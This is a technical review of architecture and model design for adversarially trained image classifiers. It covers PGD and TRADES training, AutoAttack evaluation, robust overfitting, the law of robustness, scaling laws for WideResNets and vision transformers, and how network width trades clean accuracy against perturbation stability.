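# Architecture and Model Design for Adversarially Trained Networks

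## How adversarial training works and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains neural networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The training program alters each input in this way, then adjusts the network's weights so that the network handles the altered version correctly. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and relies on three public datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

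The result of adversarial training depends on the attack, the loss function, the training data and the network's architecture. The architecture includes the number and width of the layers, how they connect, and the activation functions between them. The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because published networks rarely differ in architecture alone.

### A small change that flips the answer

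*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) analyzes a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the digit by the sign of the total. Suppose every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change raises the total, so the total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight.

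The digits have 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. If the weights averaged 0.05 in size, a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, would move the total by almost 10. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the real classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though a person can still read the digits.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction of attack. It shows, for each pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in one step. This treats the network as roughly linear near the input, which is only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along random ones. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the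 gradient after each.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, the min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution they are drawn from. 𝔼 is the average over that distribution, and f is the network, with weights θ. The perturbation δ has one number for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those numbers in absolute value, so the constraint limits the change in each pixel value to ε, the perturbation budget. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version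 of the image, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

Finding the exact inner maximum is out of reach for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}L\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The attacked image after t steps is xᵗ, and the starting image is a random point within the budget. The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and α is the step size. If a pixel value is more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back within that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

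To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks that follow gradients won't find much higher losses, though isolated worse points could still exist. But PGD adds computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

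Many later experiments replace the plain loss with TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its starting point is that the error under attack is the sum of two parts: images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The loss has one term for each part:

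$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second compares the predictions on x and an attacked version x′, without using the correct label. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets how strongly the loss penalizes a changed prediction. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. If two architectures are trained with different values of β, a difference in their accuracy may therefore reflect this trade-off rather than a better design.

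### The networks in question

Most networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. The number of channels is the layer's width.

A residual network groups its convolutions into blocks, usually two to a block. A skip connection adds each block's input to the output of its convolutions, so the block computes x + F(x), where x is the input and F is the convolutions together with their normalization and activation functions. The skip connection makes very deep networks trainable, because a block only has to compute a correction to its input. Blocks that work at the same image resolution form a stage. The stem, a single convolution before the first stage, turns the three colour values of each pixel into the first set of channels. After the last stage, the network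 averages each channel over the image, and a final layer converts the averages into one score, or logit, per class.

The WideResNet is the standard residual network for adversarial training on CIFAR. The name WRN-d-k gives its depth d, in layers, and its widening factor k. Its three stages have resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 pixels, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels. Each stage contains (d − 4)/6 blocks. The other four layers are the stem and three convolutions that adjust the skip connection at the start of each stage.

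| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the three stages | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 | 160, 320, 640 | 46 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1024 | 267 |

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, and the network computes the weights from the patches' contents. Attention can therefore relate opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring pixels. A small fully connected network then processes each patch separately. Both steps have skip connections. In the name ViT-B/16, B is the model's size ("base") and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels, so a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 196 patches. CIFAR images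 are so small that researchers use 2 by 2 patches (ViT-B/2).

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack and the budget. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 (about 3% of the pixel range) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

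These perturbation budgets are meant to preserve an image's true label, and they mostly do. However, Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people in a small study and estimated that about 10% no longer fit their original labels. That would put the practical ceiling for robust accuracy on this benchmark near 90%.

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built from four attacks with fixed settings:

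- a form of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not change when all the logits grow or shrink together;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

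Much of the worst overstatement of robustness comes from gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause an attack to miss adversarial examples. The scale of the logits alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD gets no direction in which to change the input. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy against the first attack on the list but 0% against the full set.

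*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the nine defenses it examined depended on some form of gradient masking. It also lists warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, or an unlimited perturbation budget fails to bring accuracy down to zero. AutoAttack catches many such cases, but its settings are fixed, so an unusual design also calls for an adaptive attack, which the tester builds for that particular defense. This matters for architecture because a new layer or activation function can change the gradients without making the network more robust.

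### Robust overfitting and generated images

Training for too many epochs (passes through the training data) can make an adversarially trained network less robust on test data, though extra epochs rarely hurt in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The robust test accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Larger and smaller networks also overfitted.

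The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published result for TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. The apparent advantage of the TRADES loss was therefore largely due to when training stopped, and the same confusion can affect comparisons between architectures.

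More data works even better. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) got extra images from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. Their CIFAR-10 generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method used no outside photographs. They mixed real and generated images in every training batch, with three real images for every seven generated ones when using a million generated images, and kept the number of images per epoch at 50,000.

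Without generated images, their WRN-28-10 reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best epoch and ended at 45.3%. With a million generated images, it ended at 63.5%, with no late decline. With 20 million images, larger batches and six times as many epochs, the same architecture reached 67.3%. The training recipe alone added about 13 points over the best result without generated data, far more than the gains reported for most architectural changes. Run-to-run noise is small by comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five repeats of the million-image setting.

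This recipe, with TRADES, ten PGD steps and generated images, was still the basis of strong results in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) added a term that pulls the classifier's internal features toward those of the diffusion model. Its ViT-B/2, trained with 50 million generated images, reached 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a modern convolutional network that started from pretrained weights reached 76.3% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy.

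### Why the architecture might matter

Adversarial training requires a network to give the right answer throughout a small box around each training point, not only at the point itself. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant near its training points while giving different outputs at different points. A deep network can, in principle, but it needs a more complicated decision boundary than it would need to separate the points alone, because a line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes around them. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted one class for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify clean images accurately.

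A local Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a network's output can change near an input. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 1 in the logits, the prediction is safe at a perturbation budget of 8/255 as long as that lead shrinks by no more than about 32 per unit of change in the pixel values. For layers in a chain, multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a bound for the whole, and a residual block x + F(x) contributes a factor of at most 1 plus the bound of F. Depth, width, activation functions and normalization all affect this product, and they also determine which functions the network can fit. But trained networks usually stay far below the bound, so it cannot be used to rank designs, which have to be compared through experiments.

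## How large a robust network needs to be

Mądry and colleagues tested how large a network has to be for adversarial training on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. Their smallest network had two filters in its first convolution, four in its second, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled all of these numbers. They trained each version on clean images, on images from the one-step fast gradient sign method, and on images from PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

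The smallest of these networks collapsed to a single label under PGD training. A constant answer cannot change under attack, and it is right for about one digit in ten. A network that cannot represent a robust boundary gets a lower adversarial loss this way than by classifying clean images well. As the networks grew, their final loss on attacked images fell. A much larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, reached 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

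Larger networks still needed training on a strong attack to become robust. Larger networks trained only on clean images withstood one-step attacks somewhat better than smaller ones, mostly at small perturbation budgets. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a copy ten times as wide. The wide one reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With PGD training it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, and its adversarial loss was lower than the narrow network's. But two widths cannot show how quickly the benefit runs out. A longer series is on the leaderboard of RobustBench, which lists four CIFAR-10 models from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), all trained with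 one million generated images:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) | 11 | 56.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 60.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 64.2% |
| WRN-106-16 | 415 | 64.6% |

Each doubling of the parameter count adds about 2.4 points on the first step of this table, 1.2 on the second and 0.6 on the third. The networks also differ in shape, so size may not account for all of the gain.

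### The law of robustness

A theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021, known as the law of robustness, offers one reason why robust networks might need so many parameters. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n arbitrary labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. If a function f with p parameters fits n noisy training points, then

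$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, with Euclidean distances between inputs. The symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. When p = n, Lip(f) is at least about √d, which is large for images. The bound allows Lip(f) to be near 1 only when p reaches nd.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that f fits the training data more closely than the noise level, so that f has memorized some of the noise. The weights must not be extremely large, and a small change in the weights must change f only slightly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any slowly changing function is almost constant over most of the data. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, write it as

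$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^{2}}{2cL^{2}}\Big)$$

for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, where c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy it.

The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, the outputs of a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L deviate from their average by only about L/√d, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

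For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The bound is about 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 2.1 for WRN-28-10 and 0.8 for WRN-70-16. The threshold falls among the sizes that researchers had already found useful for adversarial training, so the law appears to explain those sizes.

That match is probably a coincidence, because the 154 million figure depends heavily on d. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the images lie near a lower-dimensional surface, d should be the dimension of that surface. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10, the directions in which the images vary most, hold about 72% of the variance, and that everything after the first 512 holds about 2%. Variance is only a rough guide to dimension, but d = 512 would cut nd to 26 million,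 fewer parameters than WRN-28-10 has. Without isoperimetry, the requirement may fall much further. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that a parameter count of order n may be enough, which for CIFAR-10 means tens of thousands.

The noise assumption is just as doubtful for this dataset. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey, *VanillaBench* (2026), has 99.5% accuracy, so the clean labels contain very little noise to memorize. The version of the law that von Berg and colleagues prove for classifiers requires the training error to be below the lowest achievable error by some gap, and the bound weakens as the gap shrinks. For a family of networks that can reach 99.5%, the gap is at most about 0.005, which is too small to meet the theorem's sample-size condition with only 50,000 images. Networks trained on a long stream of new generated images have little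 chance to memorize noise, so the law places no clear constraint on them.

von Berg and colleagues wrote their version because rescaling a network's logits changes their Lipschitz constant but none of its decisions. They use the average distance from an image to the decision boundary instead, and again find that a close fit with a large distance takes about nd parameters. They also trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, until each fitted at least 99% of the training set. The estimated distance rose with width and then levelled off. The fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so this is thin evidence about WideResNets.

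Prach and Lampert came closer to testing whether size is the obstacle. They built networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1. One of these fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with guaranteed robustness to perturbations up to a Euclidean length of 1, but did far worse on test images, so the difficulty evidently lies in generalizing. Doubling the number of training images, with total training compute held fixed, added about five percentage points of guaranteed robust accuracy for perturbations up to a length of 36/255. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once the data grows by a few orders of magnitude.

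### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and data together, at the scale that diffusion models make possible. They trained eight WideResNets: WRN-28-4 (6 million parameters), WRN-40-4 (9 million), WRN-82-4 (20 million), WRN-28-12 (53 million), WRN-58-12 (122 million), WRN-82-12 (178 million), WRN-70-16 (267 million) and WRN-82-16 (316 million). They followed Wang and colleagues' recipe, with a TRADES weight of 5.

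The training images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. The worst setting had an FID of 35.5 and the best 1.65. Training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, and with rare exceptions a network saw each image once. A formula with three terms fitted the resulting losses well:

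$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B_q}{D^{0.23}}+E_q$$

$$B_q=9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28},\qquad E_q=0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and q the FID. L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third is a minimum loss that neither a larger network nor more data can lower, and it rises as image quality gets worse. In a separate fit, each drop of 0.01 in the loss corresponded to a gain of about 0.75 points in robust accuracy.

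The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit. It is less reliable for small networks on large datasets. The researchers excluded most of those runs because the networks underfitted and their losses were above the curve, although including them hardly changed the constants.

Training compute is close to 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), so doubling the network size N takes as much compute as doubling the dataset size D. A compute budget is best split where using slightly more compute on either would lower the loss equally. Because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost the same, the first two terms of the formula are about equal at this split. As the budget C grows, the best network size grows as C^0.48 and the best dataset size as C^0.52.

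The best network size depends on the quality of the data as well as the budget. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the lowest loss reached at each budget, gave an exponent of 0.56 for network size with a good generator and 0.73 with the worst one. The network learns little from extra low-quality images, so when the data is poor, more of the budget should go to parameters.

### A smaller network trained for longer

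The previous best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench that kept the standard WideResNet design was the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. It trained for 2,000 epochs, or about 100 million image presentations, on a mixture of real images and 50 million generated ones. All the scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted agree that this network was too large for its compute budget. They spent the same budget on WRN-82-8, which has less than a third of the parameters and could therefore see about 3.4 times as many images. The two loss terms below come from putting both networks into the formula, with the quality of the best generator:

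| Network | Parameters (millions) | Image presentations (millions) | Model-size term | Data term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | about 340 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 93.11% | 71.59% |

The smaller network's terms are nearly balanced, and their sum is lower by about 0.005. That predicts a gain of about 0.4 points, but the measured gain was 0.9. Some of the extra gain may come from the data, since WRN-82-8 was trained on up to 300 million distinct images from several generators. WRN-82-8 is also deeper and narrower than WRN-70-16, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Still, a network with 79 million parameters matched or beat one with 267 million at equal training compute, which is evidence against treating parameter count as the main route to robustness.

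Training compute rises only slightly when a network is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimal size. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training compute. The smaller network is usually the better choice for a classifier that will run many times after training, because each run takes less compute.

More compute raised the record. WRN-94-16, with 366 million parameters and 500 million image presentations in training, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the same rule for estimating compute, it used about seven times as much as the earlier WRN-70-16 and gained three points under AutoAttack. It was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, although a vision transformer not listed there had already passed it.

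### The predicted plateau near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, only the floor of 0.48 remains in the formula, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the floor is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84%. Accuracy approaches these limits very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect data, reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024.

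They attribute the plateau to attacked images that no longer fit their labels, which they call invalid. WRN-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle.

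Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.5%, close to the plateau in the formula. When Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. The two estimates agree at near 90%, which is suggestive, but neither is firm. The human figure comes from three raters who knew the dataset and the project. The formula's figure is 16 points above the accuracy of the best network in the study, and its floor describes WideResNets trained with one recipe, so another architecture could have a different floor.

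### Later tests of the scaling laws

Few later experiments have tested these laws directly. All 98 robust models that Bunzel counted on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. The closest check, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), used another architecture. Its ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. Replacing it with the larger ViT-L/2, which takes a little over three times as long per training step, raised accuracy to 72.2%. Training the ViT-B/2 for three times as many epochs raised it to 72.5%. For roughly the same extra compute, longer training did at least as well as a larger network, as the laws for WideResNets would suggest. Training the ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs gave 75.0%.

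*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a steadier benefit from size across many vision models: the average attack success rate fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks included random perturbations, geometric masks and common image corruptions, which are much weaker than AutoAttack, and the larger models had often been trained on more and better data. In language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger text classifiers needed less adversarial training, relative to their pretraining compute, to reach a robustness target.

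## What extra width does to accuracy and stability

The scaling laws above describe the TRADES loss as a whole, but extra width does not improve both of its terms. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, tracked the two terms separately while training a WRN-34-1 and a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The wider network had a lower loss on clean images but a higher penalty for predictions that changed under attack.

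### Correct, stable and robust images

An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues named the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. It includes images whose prediction is wrong and stays the same under attack. The robust images are those that are both correct and stable:

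$$S_{\text{robust}}=S_{\text{correct}}\cap S_{\text{stable}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 test images as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose a network tested on 100 images has a clean accuracy of 80%, a perturbation stability of 70% and a robust accuracy of 55%. A wider network correctly classifies four of the images the first got wrong, two of them stable, but three of the 55 robust images become unstable. Clean accuracy rises to 84%, stability falls to 67%, and robust accuracy falls to 54%. If only one robust image had become unstable, robust accuracy would have risen to 56%.

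A network that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable. Stability falls as the network learns to tell classes apart. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from it. They also trace robust overfitting mainly to a loss of stability late in training, not to worse performance on clean images.

### Four widths at the same loss weight

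Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 networks with widening factors of 1, 3, 5 and 10, using TRADES with the recommended weight of 6 (λ in their notation, β in the TRADES formula given earlier). At the epoch with the best robust accuracy, wider networks had higher clean accuracy, but stability fell with every increase in width. Robust accuracy rose up to factor 5 and was slightly lower at factor 10.

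They then repeated the experiment three times for factors 1, 5 and 10, with six values of λ from 6 to 21 and a learning rate that fell quickly after epoch 75 to limit overfitting. The table gives the averages under a 20-step PGD attack, at λ = 6 and at the best λ for each width:

| Widening factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
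| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

The evidence that the widest network was less robust overall is weak. At λ = 6, factor 5 led factor 10 by only 0.27 points, less than the spread of 0.39 among the runs at factor 10. In a separate test of the same settings, factor 10 led under three other attacks, by 0.6 points under FAB and by 0.9 under both Square Attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one.

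Stability fell with width because the wider network gave fewer stable wrong answers, not because its correct answers were easier to overturn. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of images with a stable wrong answer, which dropped from 21.5% at factor 1 to 13.1% at factor 10, more than the fall in stability itself. Of the images that each network classified correctly, 62.7% stayed correct under attack at factor 1, 64.5% at factor 5 and 63.8% at factor 10. Stable wrong answers may be overcounted, because standard PGD raises the loss on the correct label, which does little to change an answer that is already wrong.

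The claim that extra width reduces stability has more support under plain adversarial training. With the ordinary PGD loss, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 62.1% at width factor 1 to 59.3% at factor 5 and 58.5% at factor 10. Robust accuracy still rose, from 48.0% at factor 1 to 50.9% at factor 5 and 50.1% at factor 10, because the wider networks classified many more clean images correctly. On ImageNet, with a faster form of adversarial training, doubling the width of a 50-layer network lowered stability from 72.3% to 70.1% but raised robust accuracy from 38.3% to 51.7%.

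### Raising the loss weight with the width

The best λ in the table rises from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network gets wider. Tuning λ adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy at width factor 1 but 2.25 points at factor 10, where it also lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points. A researcher who tunes λ on a small network and reuses it on a large one will therefore underestimate the benefit of width. Raising λ also helped in plain adversarial training. Wu and colleagues rewrote its loss as the clean loss plus λ times the rise in loss under attack, and doubling λ from its usual value of 1 raised the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 50.1% to 55.8%.

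Searching for λ on a wide network is expensive, so they proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR). The researcher first tunes λ on a very narrow network and records ζ, the ratio of the clean loss to the stability penalty at the end of training. While the wide network trains, the program adjusts λ to keep its ratio near the same value:

$$\lambda_t=\max\!\Big(\lambda_{t-1}+0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\ell_{\text{clean}}}{\ell_{\text{stability}}}\Big),\ 0\Big)$$

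If the stability penalty is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio drops below ζ and λ rises. The experiments used a ζ of 30, taken from a network with widening factor 0.5. WAR produced λ values of 9.1, 14.4 and 16.4 for factors 1, 5 and 10, close to those found by the full search. For WRN-34-10, WAR reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, while the search reached 56.43% in 192.

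Raising λ from 6 to 18 at width factor 10 increased robust accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD, but only by 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.4 under Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, the WRN-34-10 trained with WAR reached 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES model, but the two also had different learning-rate schedules. When Wu and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, the best λ they tried for WRN-34-10 was 12, and it gained only 0.3 points over λ = 6. The best λ therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the width.

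With a suitable λ and 500,000 additional unlabelled images, extra width still improved robustness on CIFAR-10. WAR reached 60.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with WRN-28-10 and 61.8% with WRN-28-20. Later experiments have not always adjusted λ for width. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, used a TRADES weight of 5 for networks with widening factors from 4 to 16. If the best weight also rises with width when generated images are plentiful, their scaling laws underestimate the robustness that the widest networks can reach.

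*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found a related pattern in adapted pretrained networks, where the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training grew with network size. That fits the idea that large networks benefit from an explicit stability term, although size in that study includes more than width.

### The argument from the neural tangent kernel

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why width should reduce stability. Their argument starts from the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the image anywhere within the perturbation budget. If that slope is K, an attack with budget ε can raise the loss by at most εK, so a larger K allows a larger stability penalty.

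To relate K to width, they use results about the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly during training, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\big\rangle$$

Here θ₀ is the set of starting weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another, by taking the inner product of the gradients of the two images' outputs with respect to the weights. In the limit of infinite width and tiny learning steps, the kernel stays constant throughout training, as St-Arnaud (2025) explains in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*. Theorists call this lazy training, and it makes the final network predictable from its architecture, starting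 weights and training data.

The theorem covers a fully connected network with H layers of m units and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The first and last layers stay fixed, and the other weights stay very close to their starting values. Under these conditions, with high probability,

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big\|\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y\big)\big\|_2=O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

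The proof writes the slope as a product of weight matrices in which the ReLUs switch off some units. At the starting weights, this product is at most of order √(mH). Training and the perturbation both change the product, but the bound keeps the same order if they are small enough. A tenfold increase in width therefore raises the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

But this is an upper bound on how fast the slope can grow with width, so it does not prove that the slope grows at all. The theorem also assumes much smaller perturbations than those used in practice. The perturbation's Euclidean length must be below a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, and H⁶ is a million for ten layers. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.7. The theorem also does not include λ, so it cannot explain why narrow and wide networks do better with different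 values of λ.

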